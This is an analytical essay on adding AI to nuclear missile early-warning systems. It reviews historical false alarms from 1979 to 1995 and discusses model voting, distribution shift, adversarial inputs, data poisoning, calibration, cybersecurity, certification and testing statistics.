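A second channel can be most useful when it reports nothing, provided that staff know it is working. Suppose that during the crisis one channel raises an alarm while the other, which would detect 99% of attacks, does not. The chance that the attack is real falls from 50% to about 1%.

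A better detector can also make a mistaken launch more likely in a crisis. With a tenth of the false alarms, a single alarm would mean a 91% chance that an attack was real. A leader who would launch only if at least 90% sure of an attack would never launch on one alarm from the old detector, but would on one from the new detector. About one in eleven of those launches would be a response to a false alarm. The leader reads the evidence correctly in both cases, so the danger does not depend on anyone trusting the system too much.

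### Putting it to a vote

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models would vote on a warning. Shaw and colleagues expect this to reduce false warnings caused by bias, hallucination (plausible but invented output) or other model errors. Their study draws on interviews with 32 experts, so the proposal is an informed suggestion rather than a test result.

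A voting rule is a kind of threshold. Suppose three models are each as accurate as the original channel, and the prior probability is 1 in 1,000,000.

| Votes needed for an alarm | Attacks missed | Chance alarm is real, errors independent | Chance alarm is real, 1% of false alarms shared by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 25% | 7% |
| All three | 3% | 99.9% | 9% |

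If three models make independent errors, an alarm from all three is almost certainly real, though requiring them to agree misses 3% of attacks. But if they share 1% of their false alarms, a unanimous alarm is real only 9% of the time. Adding more models barely changes that figure. With ten, it falls to about 8%, because each extra model is another chance to miss a real attack.

So the proposal depends on how distinct the models are. Voting can remove a mistake peculiar to one model, such as an odd association it picked up in training, but not an error in the data that all the models receive. If sunlight off a cloud looks like a missile plume to the only satellite with a view, all three models will receive the same misleading image. Training is another likely source of shared error. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that developers would need synthetic data (artificial examples made by algorithms)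 because no large-scale nuclear attack has ever happened. If one set of simulations misrepresents what an attack looks like, three models trained on it could all make the same mistake.

Real differences between systems can also cause confusion. In the 1980s, NORAD's computers and those at the three other main command posts did not process data identically. GAO warned that the two kinds of system could assess an attack differently and cause some momentary confusion about its size. Officers with a few minutes to decide would need to know beforehand how to interpret such a disagreement.

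Combining the outputs of several models would be much more useful if each model took data from a different sensor, through separate software, than if they all used one feed. Most of the benefit would then come from the separate sensors.

### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. The Archive calls the popular "wrong tape" story a distortion. In that version, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm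 that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

The best declassified account is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed to the national security adviser. According to Brown, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because some sensor data reached them directly as well as through NORAD. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites had detected no launches either. Officers judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.)

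Accounts also differ on how far the military reacted. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had reason to reassure him, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved.

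A classifier would not have helped, because the simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack and an accurate classifier should have labelled it as one. A modern classifier might have been unusually confident, because it would have learned what an attack looks like from similar simulations.

A fault detector, a program that looks for errors in the warning system itself, could have helped by requiring a matching sensor report for every missile on the display. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon made roughly this comparison by eye. The rule is simple enough that a programmer could have written it in 1979.

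Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had made a recurrence impossible. In March 1980, NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference after a simulated target was mistaken for a real one during trials of a radar not yet in service, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). NORAD later spent $16 million to move its software testing to a separate site.

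### 1980: a chip that wrote twos

The false alarms of June 1980 started in a multiplexer, a device that put data into message form and did no analysis. NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to a chip in the multiplexer that was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

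The analyst Pavel Podvig, writing on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), pieced together what followed on 3 June from several declassified accounts that do not fully agree. At about 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, a SAC duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. At 2:31, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles at 2:37 and soon afterwards 220, all of them supposedly already landed.

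NORAD judged the information false at 2:40. Nine minutes later, the duty officer at the Pentagon still raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57.

The best-known story about false alarms probably comes from the same night. According to Robert Gates's memoir, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the three o'clock call much better.

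Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that three things revealed the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD's own staff never saw the false figures. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, explains that NORAD's display received its data by a separate route, so its staff had no way of knowing what they were sending to everyone else.

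A classifier would have been useless here either way, because the fault lay downstream of the analysis. Even if it had scored every sensor track perfectly, the multiplexer would still have sent out twos. The right remedy was fault detection, and NORAD added several forms of it: programs that compared each outgoing message with the data that went into it, a display of what NORAD was transmitting, and a line-check message in a different format. SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but after the change usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

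Fault detectors can fail as well. After 3 June, engineers installed an automatic check to stop the error from recurring. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault and find its source. On 6 June the false missiles reappeared, the check did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a general weakness of rule-based automation, which can only follow the rules it has and so often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee.

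Machine learning might do better, because a model trained on normal traffic could flag anything unusual, including faults nobody has thought of. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using AI to recognise patterns of error and diagnose faulty sensors, but note that the scarcity of examples of warning systems failing is an obstacle. There were even fewer examples in 1980, when NORAD's spokesmen thought its computers or communications sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June that year.

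Even the diagnosis of the chip is incomplete. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests. Podvig adds that random twos don't explain the 9,000 missiles on one command post's display on 28 May, or the six on the Pentagon's on 6 June. NORAD's safest response was its switch to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, because that did not depend on the diagnosis.

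A better fault detector may also have saved little time on 3 June. Staff concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, yet the alert went on for half an hour. Podvig finds no good reason for this and suspects that it would have helped if the operators' checklists had included an option to declare the display untrustworthy. Staff continued the alert despite having several reasons to stop, and an automatic fault warning would have added one more.

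People who studied the episode disagreed about how serious it was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the outcome might have been worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

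A computer error was fairly unlikely to coincide with a Soviet missile test. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. If two or three computer errors a year occurred at random, one would fall in the same half-hour as a test only once in a century or two. A crisis is a bigger worry because it can raise the prior probability of an attack for weeks.

Brown also warned Carter about the opposite mistake, saying that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real alarm. Reducing false alarms would therefore lower the risk of missing an attack, even if no false alarm ever came close to causing a war.

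### 1983: sunlight and five missiles

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one land-based missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The standard account relies on the recollections of Petrov and other officers rather than declassified files, so its details are less certain than those of the American cases. In that account, sunlight reflected off high clouds reached a satellite's sensors at an unlucky angle, and the software classified the bright spots as missile plumes. Petrov distrusted the new system and thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles. Soviet radars later detected nothing.

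Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' rule. Suppose the tension of that autumn had given the alarm a 50% chance of being real, that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, and that false alarms usually involve just a few. The small number of missiles would then lower the chance of a real attack to about 1%. The tension is well documented. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret 1990 American review that concluded the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

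Together, the five reports were little more evidence of an attack than one would have been, because they all came from the same satellite system and, it turned out, were caused by the same sunlight. Five reports from independent sensors would have been close to proof.

A classifier has a better chance of helping in this incident than in the other three. A missile's plume moves along an accelerating path for several minutes, while a reflection shifts with the angle of the sun. A program trained on examples of both could learn the difference. But the satellites had only recently entered service, so engineers might not yet have recorded this particular alignment of sun, cloud and sensor. A classifier trained before that night could have made the same mistake as the existing software, which by Petrov's account gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Engineers who understood the problem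 could instead have calculated where reflections would appear and written a rule to discount them. A fault detector would probably have found nothing, since no part had broken.

Petrov's argument would be risky to build into software because it assumes that a real attack would be large. An enemy trying to kill the leadership or blind the radars before the main strike might well begin with a handful of missiles, which a program following his argument would discount. Russia has kept a role for the person on duty. According to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership while the operator reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking the warning if an error seems likely.

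### 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995 a large research rocket lifted off from an island on the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Inter Press Service recounts that it looked to Russian radar operators like the start of an American nuclear attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his portable nuclear command system. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. After several minutes the rocket's track showed that it was not heading for Russia. Specialists still argue about how dangerous the episode was, and no public Russian records settle the matter.

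The radar worked, so a fault detector would have found nothing wrong. The object was a multi-stage rocket climbing from a direction in which Russia expected American submarines, and a classifier would have been right to call it a rocket. The classifier might have recognised a research rocket by its steep path or its acceleration, but this one was larger than those Norway had usually launched, so earlier examples would have been a poor guide.

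The crews didn't have Norway's notice of the launch, although their own government did. A simple database could have compared the time and place of the launch with the notice. Software that collects scattered messages might also have found it, and this is a realistic use for a language model if it has access to the foreign ministry's mail.

### Two alarms that suit a classifier better

Brown's reports and the Senate investigation cover two other Threat Assessment Conferences from the same period, both triggered by sensor data. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom took the Pentagon's call at four in the morning, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes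 he had left.

On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Early in a missile's flight, software can predict only a range of possible impact points, known as the threat fan. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

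Better software could plausibly have shortened or prevented both alarms. A classifier might have recognised the rocket body by its speed and angle of descent, and a better model of Soviet missiles might have narrowed the fan sooner. But these improvements may not have required machine learning. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that NORAD's computers were not powerful enough to use its most accurate methods to track most of the roughly 4,000 known objects in orbit. A faster computer using existing methods might have predicted more precisely where the rocket body would come down.

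GAO considered the computer failures of 1979 and 1980 preventable, but it expected sensors to keep producing false launch reports because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985 GAO reported that false events had continued despite NORAD's repairs. A classifier can reduce the sensor errors if it has examples to learn from. But the two alarms that showed the most missiles on American screens came from inside the computer system, where checking the equipment mattered more than recognising missiles.

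## What new ways to fail does AI bring into a warning system?

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from computers running hand-written programs. A trained model can fail in the same ways. It also depends on training examples that may be missing or corrupted, and it usually needs more software, more suppliers and more frequent changes than the program it replaces.

### Training for an attack nobody has recorded

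No warning system has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers train their models on missile tests, space launches, conventional wars and synthetic data. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, along with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, while a test usually involves one or two missiles from a known range, with every sensor working. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) lists a lack of good-quality data among the factors that could slow the adoption of AI in nuclear forces. The shortage is probably worse for countries that came late to satellite warning. China, for example, still seems to be building up its network of radars and satellites, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026).

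Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It does harm because training reinforces any pattern that separates the examples, including patterns that have nothing to do with missiles. Suppose every missile in the training data rose from one of five test ranges, and every harmless flash came from somewhere else. A model could score almost perfectly by learning the five locations. It would also do well on recordings the developers set aside for testing, because those came from the same ranges, but it could miss a missile launched from a submarine.

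Radar researchers have found a milder version of this problem. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained to recognise targets in radar images rely too heavily on the background around the target.

The best recent measurements come from small, dim targets in infrared images, which are a fair stand-in for a distant missile. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on each of three public collections of such images after training them on the other two. One detector, MSHNet, found 95% of the targets in one collection, 87% in another and 78% in the last. Its false alarms varied more, from 15 wrongly flagged pixels per million to 112. A developer who had tested only on the first collection would have expected the detector to miss about 5% of targets, but it missed as many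 as 22% elsewhere. Some of that gap may be because the other collections are harder, not because they are unfamiliar.

Fu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They used a standard mathematical technique to break each image into waves. The strength of the waves was similar in all three collections, but their phase, which determines where they line up to form edges, differed. So the researchers built a network that varies the phase during training and must learn patterns that persist despite the changes. Adding this to MSHNet cut the worst false-alarm rate from 112 pixels per million to 42 and raised detection in that collection from 87% to 90%. Averaged over the three collections, the improved detector still missed one target in ten.

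In the same experiment, some training methods designed to raise scores on a single collection gave no benefit on unfamiliar images, and a few made performance worse, so a higher benchmark score may not mean better detection in service. Hand-written detection rules don't depend on training data, but they performed much worse, so distribution shift is a poor reason to go back to them. On the collection where MSHNet found 87% of the targets, the oldest hand-written method found 70% and wrongly flagged more than five times as many pixels.

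Engineers can at least test whether a model has learned to recognize the setting instead of the target. *Ivan-ISTD* (2025) introduced a benchmark for spotting small drones in infrared images, with training and test images taken from different settings. A model that has learned the setting instead of the drone should score badly, which would reveal the problem before anyone relies on the model.

They can also try to make the missing examples. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 synthetic thermal images by placing computer models of drones against AI-generated backgrounds. They trained some detectors on these images alone and others on just 100 real ones, and tested them all on 3,000 real images. In two of the three families of detector, training on the synthetic images alone never worked better than training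 on the 100 real ones. The exception was a family that learned almost nothing from the 100 real images. Training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards worked best, and improved every model tested.

Liiv and colleagues could partly explain why. Real drones heat unevenly, so their images contain sharp changes in temperature. A measure of these changes was more than four times higher in the real images than in the synthetic ones. The synthetic backgrounds also had more detail than a real thermal camera usually records. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so small differences between models mean little, but the main pattern was consistent.

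A modest number of recordings can correct a simulation, which should help AI recognise a type of missile that other countries test often. No recordings of a mass attack exist. Developers can combine single launches into a simulated salvo, but they cannot check the result against a real one. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty. There are too few labelled images of real methane plumes to check the simulated ones fully, so flaws in the simulation appear only when the trained model processes real satellite data. Methane researchers can then fix the simulation and try again, but warning staff might discover the flaw during an attack.

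Another technique makes better use of unlabelled data. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) uses it to detect fires, which occupy a tiny share of the pixels in satellite images. The model first learns what the Earth normally looks like by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled infrared images, then learns to recognise fires from labelled examples. Warning satellites have recorded decades of clouds, sunlight and industrial heat, so the same method could well reduce false alarms. It would do less to prevent missed attacks, because the archive contains no attacks.

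### Altered inputs and corrupted data

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or network false signals that look real. It can mislead a person or a hand-written rule as easily as a trained model. An adversarial example is more specific to machine learning. It is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model give the wrong answer, although a person might notice nothing odd.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's score depends on 10,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to any one of them moves the score by 0.001. Random changes to every pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.1. If someone chooses the changes so that they all move the score in the same direction, it moves by 10. A model can therefore pass every test with ordinary sensor noise and still fail when someone deliberately changes each pixel by no more than the noise does.

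An enemy could also corrupt the training data, which engineers call data poisoning. The model then learns a false pattern, and may pass every test if none contains that pattern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, where participants judged that the risk of poisoning was still high. Hays warns that an enemy could also manipulate the data that allies share.

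Recent experiments have found weaknesses in several kinds of sensor model. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simple patches misled infrared detectors of pedestrians and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues found that slight distortions of radar images significantly reduced the accuracy of leading recognition networks. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports attacks that had high success rates with real objects as well as digital images, and the existing defences it tested did not work. A detector designed for that attack reached an F1 score of up to 99%, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. This result gives little indication of how well the detector would catch new kinds of attack.

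None of these experiments used a missile-warning sensor, and the results probably exaggerate the danger to one. A rocket plume is much harder to disguise than a parked car. A researcher can also study a model, adjust an object and try again, but an enemy would usually have no access to the classified model and no way of learning whether a trick had worked. A surprise attack would therefore depend on a deception that had never been tested against the real system.

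A saboteur who only wanted to cause confusion could accept a much lower chance of success. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) warns that poisoned data could paralyse decisions. If officers know that some data are false but not which, they may stop trusting the accurate data too.

The most established defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. *ARMOR* (2026) calls it particularly effective for radar images but notes that it often requires larger networks. The extra computation matters on a satellite with limited power. Developers also usually measure the protection against changes up to a chosen size, but an enemy could make larger ones. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* proposes adding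 the physics of heat radiation to the training, which may make a model rely on features that are harder to fake.

An older defence, checking infrared data against a separate radar channel, may be better than either. Altering an infrared image doesn't change the radar echo, so the radar result would still be correct. This protection is weaker if one model processes both kinds of data, because a single fault could then make both results wrong (a common-cause error).

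### High confidence in a wrong answer

A classifier typically computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into percentages. With two categories, missile and harmless, a common formula is:

confidence that it is a missile = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Here g is the missile score minus the harmless score. A gap g of 6 gives a confidence of 99.8%. The formula doesn't measure whether the object resembles anything in the training data, so a new kind of weapon or reflection also gets a confidence percentage, which may be very high.

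A model can be badly miscalibrated even when nothing unfamiliar happens, because its percentages depend on the mix of real and false tracks in its training data. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of each, and that a score of 90% is right nine times out of ten on that mix. Space Force operations see about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. At that ratio, a track scored at 90% has only a 0.7% chance of being real (9 / (9 + 1,200)), even though the model distinguishes real tracks from false ones as well as it did before.

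Engineers can correct this kind of error by adjusting the percentages for the true mix, or by dividing every gap by a constant chosen so that the scores match results on fresh data. Dividing a gap of 6 by 3, for example, lowers the confidence from 99.8% to 88%. But a constant chosen on peacetime data may be wrong in a crisis. Checking the highest scores also takes a lot of data, since a calibrated score of 99.9% is wrong only about once in 1,000 cases. The published result for Northrop Grumman's missile-track classifier gives the share of false tracks it removed but doesn't include how well its confidence scores matched reality.

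If a large neural network gives a false alarm with high confidence, engineers may be unable to find the cause. Older systems could be overconfident too. In 1983 the Soviet satellite system gave its false alarm the highest reliability rating, and the report passed the prescribed checks, as bidt, a Bavarian research institute, points out. But engineers could later trace that error to sunlight and correct the program. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that everything a neural network has learned is stored in a vast set of numbers, from which people generally can't extract rules they understand. Its answers can be explained statistically, but not causally. He adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth to compare it with. In nuclear warning, the final ground truth is whether missiles actually arrive.

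Lin's main example is less convincing. He argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have interpreted the 1979 simulation as a real attack. That would be true if the simulation had replaced the data from every sensor. But an AI that received the same direct sensor reports as the officers could have rejected the display, as they did. It would have failed if it had received only NORAD's processed picture, so the system's inputs matter at least as much as the model.

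Various tools give a partial view of what a model is doing. Fu and colleagues used heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected the result, and found that one simpler network responded to irrelevant regions. A heat map can reveal that a model relies on the background, but it can't show that the model uses the right features for a good reason. When software explains a score in words, the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the score.

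Hays recommends that NC3 software follow clear, sequential steps and undergo independent audits, including exercises in which experts try to break it. He identifies company secrecy and excessive compartmentalisation in government as major obstacles. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems with transparent, predictable and verifiable reasoning, and that missile warning relies on rule-based programs. The preference makes sense, but the infrared experiments suggest that it may reduce accuracy considerably. One way to limit that loss is to have a trained model find faint tracks and a simple rule check whether each one moves as a rocket could.

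### A larger target for hackers

A trained model needs training data, software to process the data, computers to train on and a channel for delivering new versions. An intruder could tamper with any of these without going near a sensor. The United States is also replacing analogue NC3 equipment with digital systems, which Hays expects to create new weaknesses in networks and supply chains.

Connections add to the risk. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. If each of 300 connections independently had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise that year would be 26% (1 − 0.999^300). One compromised connection might give an intruder a way in, though it would not necessarily corrupt the combined picture. The Space Development Agency's planned network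 will add many more nodes, with at least 300 to 500 satellites according to GAO (2026).

Keeping a network off the internet helps but doesn't guarantee safety. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached isolated Iranian centrifuges by 2010, and the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders got into government networks through a software supplier. They recommend that designers assume someone has already broken in. Shaw and colleagues give a physical example from 2024, when someone hid explosives in pagers that Hezbollah had bought through a commercial supply chain. Nuclear forces now depend on commercial software enough that supply-chain attacks are relevant to them.

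AI can help both attackers and defenders. The specialists at the 2025 workshop expected it to make hacking more efficient. Hays describes work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on autonomous programs meant to protect critical networks. He suggests that AI could also detect jamming or an intrusion and reroute communications faster than people can. Hays gives no measurements of how well either side is doing in his January 2026 study, and no government appears to have published any for NC3 networks, so claims that attack or defence is winning there are based on reasoning rather than data.

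Defenders of NC3 have some advantages over those of an ordinary office network. They can limit which programs run, and much of the traffic follows fixed formats, so unusual activity should be easier to notice. Their main disadvantage is slow repairs, because they have to test and approve changes to nuclear systems.

AI could favour attackers even if it helps both sides equally. Suppose a defender needs 100 days to find a flaw and another 90 to test and approve the repair, while an attacker needs 200 days to find and exploit the same flaw. The repair arrives ten days early. If AI makes the defender's search and the attacker's work ten times faster, but testing and approval still take 90 days, the attacker is ready on day 20 and the repair arrives on day 100. The defender still finds the flaw first, but the system is exposed for 80 days. Older, isolated equipment may therefore remain fairly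 safe while newly connected systems become more vulnerable.

Automatic defence can also cause problems. A program that disconnects a suspect sensor during a crisis leaves warning staff with less data and another silent sensor to explain. Hays puts spoofing-detection software in his highest risk category if it can also trigger retaliation automatically.

### Certifying software that changes

The Department of the Air Force's nuclear certification programme covers procedures, equipment, software, facilities, people and organisations. A department instruction (2020) refers to a master list of certified items. The department's 60-page *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) is mandatory. Engineers were rewriting it in June 2025, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

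These rules are designed for items that stay the same after certification. In a related manual, the Department of the Air Force accepts some ordinary equipment without separate certification only if it is in its "original, unmodified condition" and staff use it in its intended environment. Changes that could affect the equipment's software need approval.

There are sound reasons to leave a warning system unchanged and closed to outside connections. A test provides evidence about the version engineers tested, and if nobody changes that version, each year of successful service adds more. Closing the system to outside connections limits the inputs it can receive, so a test can cover a larger share of them. It also gives intruders fewer ways in.

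The Air Force manuals apply to nuclear weapon systems. Warning sensors need a different approval before they can feed Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment, the system that confirms an attack for the president. To qualify, sensors must have acceptable rates of false alarms and false detections and must keep working through a nuclear attack, said Derek Tournear, then director of the Space Development Agency, as ExecutiveGov (2022) reported. He had no date for the agency's tracking satellites to qualify, according to Breaking Defense (2022). They almost certainly have not qualified since, because none of the operational satellites had launched by mid-October 2026.

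Fusion software makes it difficult to separate certified sensors' data from the rest. If a program combines data from 20 certified sensors with data from 280 others, nobody has certified the picture it produces. Staff could keep one display for certified data and another for all the data, but the second would still influence them, especially if it showed an attack that the first did not.

Updates to an AI model can also cause failures. SCSP (2025), an American think tank, proposes that developers continuously retrain the models in a system for predicting wars. That may suit political forecasting, where analysts treat each output as one piece of evidence among many. But in missile warning, every retrained version is a new program with its own possible errors, and the old version's test results may not apply to it.

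Freezing the model doesn't solve this, because the agency will keep replacing its tracking satellites and rivals will introduce new missiles. The data a frozen model receives would differ more and more from its training data, and it would become less reliable. Engineers have to choose between keeping a model when the evidence that it works is old and switching to a newer model with less evidence.

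### How many tests would be enough?

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%, which is roughly 3/p trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed if each day is one trial |
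|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 8,200 years |

To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

Trials for false alarms are much easier to collect than trials for missed missiles. At the rates in its monthly figures, the Space Force could gather 3,000 harmless events in about two weeks but would need about 45 years to gather 3,000 real ones. Hayes's higher count would shorten that 45-year wait to between 150 and 500 shifts, but the sample would still contain no nuclear attack.

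The trials also have to be independent, but launches of the same missile from the same place are not. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group of similar trials and r is the correlation within a group. If 3,000 launches come in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 275 independent trials. That supports a failure rate below about 1 in 90, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would support.

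Using two separate channels may not reduce the amount of testing a warning system needs. Independent errors rarely coincide, but testers would need evidence that the channels' errors are independent, and getting it can take as many trials as testing the pair directly.

Frequent updates weaken the evidence further. A model that misses 1 missile in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of getting through a 3,000-trial test without a miss. If developers submit 20 such versions, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same recordings is quicker, since a computer can replay years of data overnight, but developers may gradually tune their models to those recordings.

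Engineers can reduce the risk by running each new version alongside the certified one for months and comparing the results before operators rely on it. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which Hays describes, aims to certify how AI systems behave in new or hostile conditions. AI may also help with these checks, since Saalman lists nuclear certification among the areas where the United States may already use it. But participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or measures for deciding whether a proposed use of AI in NC3 is acceptable.

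For now, testing can support a modest claim, for example that a filter rarely mislabels the kinds of launch that satellites record every week. It can't show that a model will miss fewer than one in a million missiles, or that it will recognise a mass attack at all.

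## Does AI help leaders and operators judge a warning?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command often argue that it would give leaders more time to think. An American president has at most seven minutes to choose a response, according to Blair's timetable, and software could save time in the steps before that decision. Critics expect armed forces to use faster software to speed up the whole procedure, which would leave the president with no more time than before.

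### More minutes or a shorter procedure

The warning teams take about three minutes of that timetable to assess a launch. Software that did this in seconds could bring the president into the conference almost three minutes sooner. That would raise the maximum from seven minutes to nearly ten and roughly double Lewis's estimate of two or three.

A faster computer can't shorten most of the other steps, such as finding the president, connecting the advisers and explaining the options. The missiles still wouldn't reach the radars' field of view before minute 10. All the extra time would therefore come before radar confirmation, when the president has only satellite data to consider. That time would still be useful, if only because more advisers could join the call.

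The president gets the minutes the software saves only if the deadline for deciding stays the same. That is plausible, because the flight time of the enemy's missiles sets the deadline and a president gains little by deciding early. Staff would also have to accept the software's assessment rather than spend those minutes checking it, which is reasonable only if the software is very reliable.

Governments might shrink the procedure because the software is faster, by cutting warning staff or dropping a human check that had become the slowest step. A government ready to give up launch on warning because seven minutes seemed too few might keep it because ten seemed enough. Rivals could also take away the added time. If an enemy based its missiles five minutes closer, the president would have five minutes instead of ten.

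Experience in conventional warfare gives some support to the critics. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, Pentagon software that combines data and helps staff find targets. An American unit of 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders seem to have used the saved time to strike more targets rather than to think longer about each one.

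The comparison is imperfect because a targeting staff gains by working quickly through a long list of targets, while a president facing one possible attack has no such list. But warning staff also have a queue during a war, and their commanders could use faster software to get by with fewer people.

Some supporters of AI accept that speed can do harm. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, oppose restricting these models in national security work but note that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow events down. No public exercise seems to have measured how long leaders deliberate with and without such software. The claim that AI gives leaders more time is therefore a prediction about how governments will use the technology.

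### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Extra minutes help only if people use them to question what they are told. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

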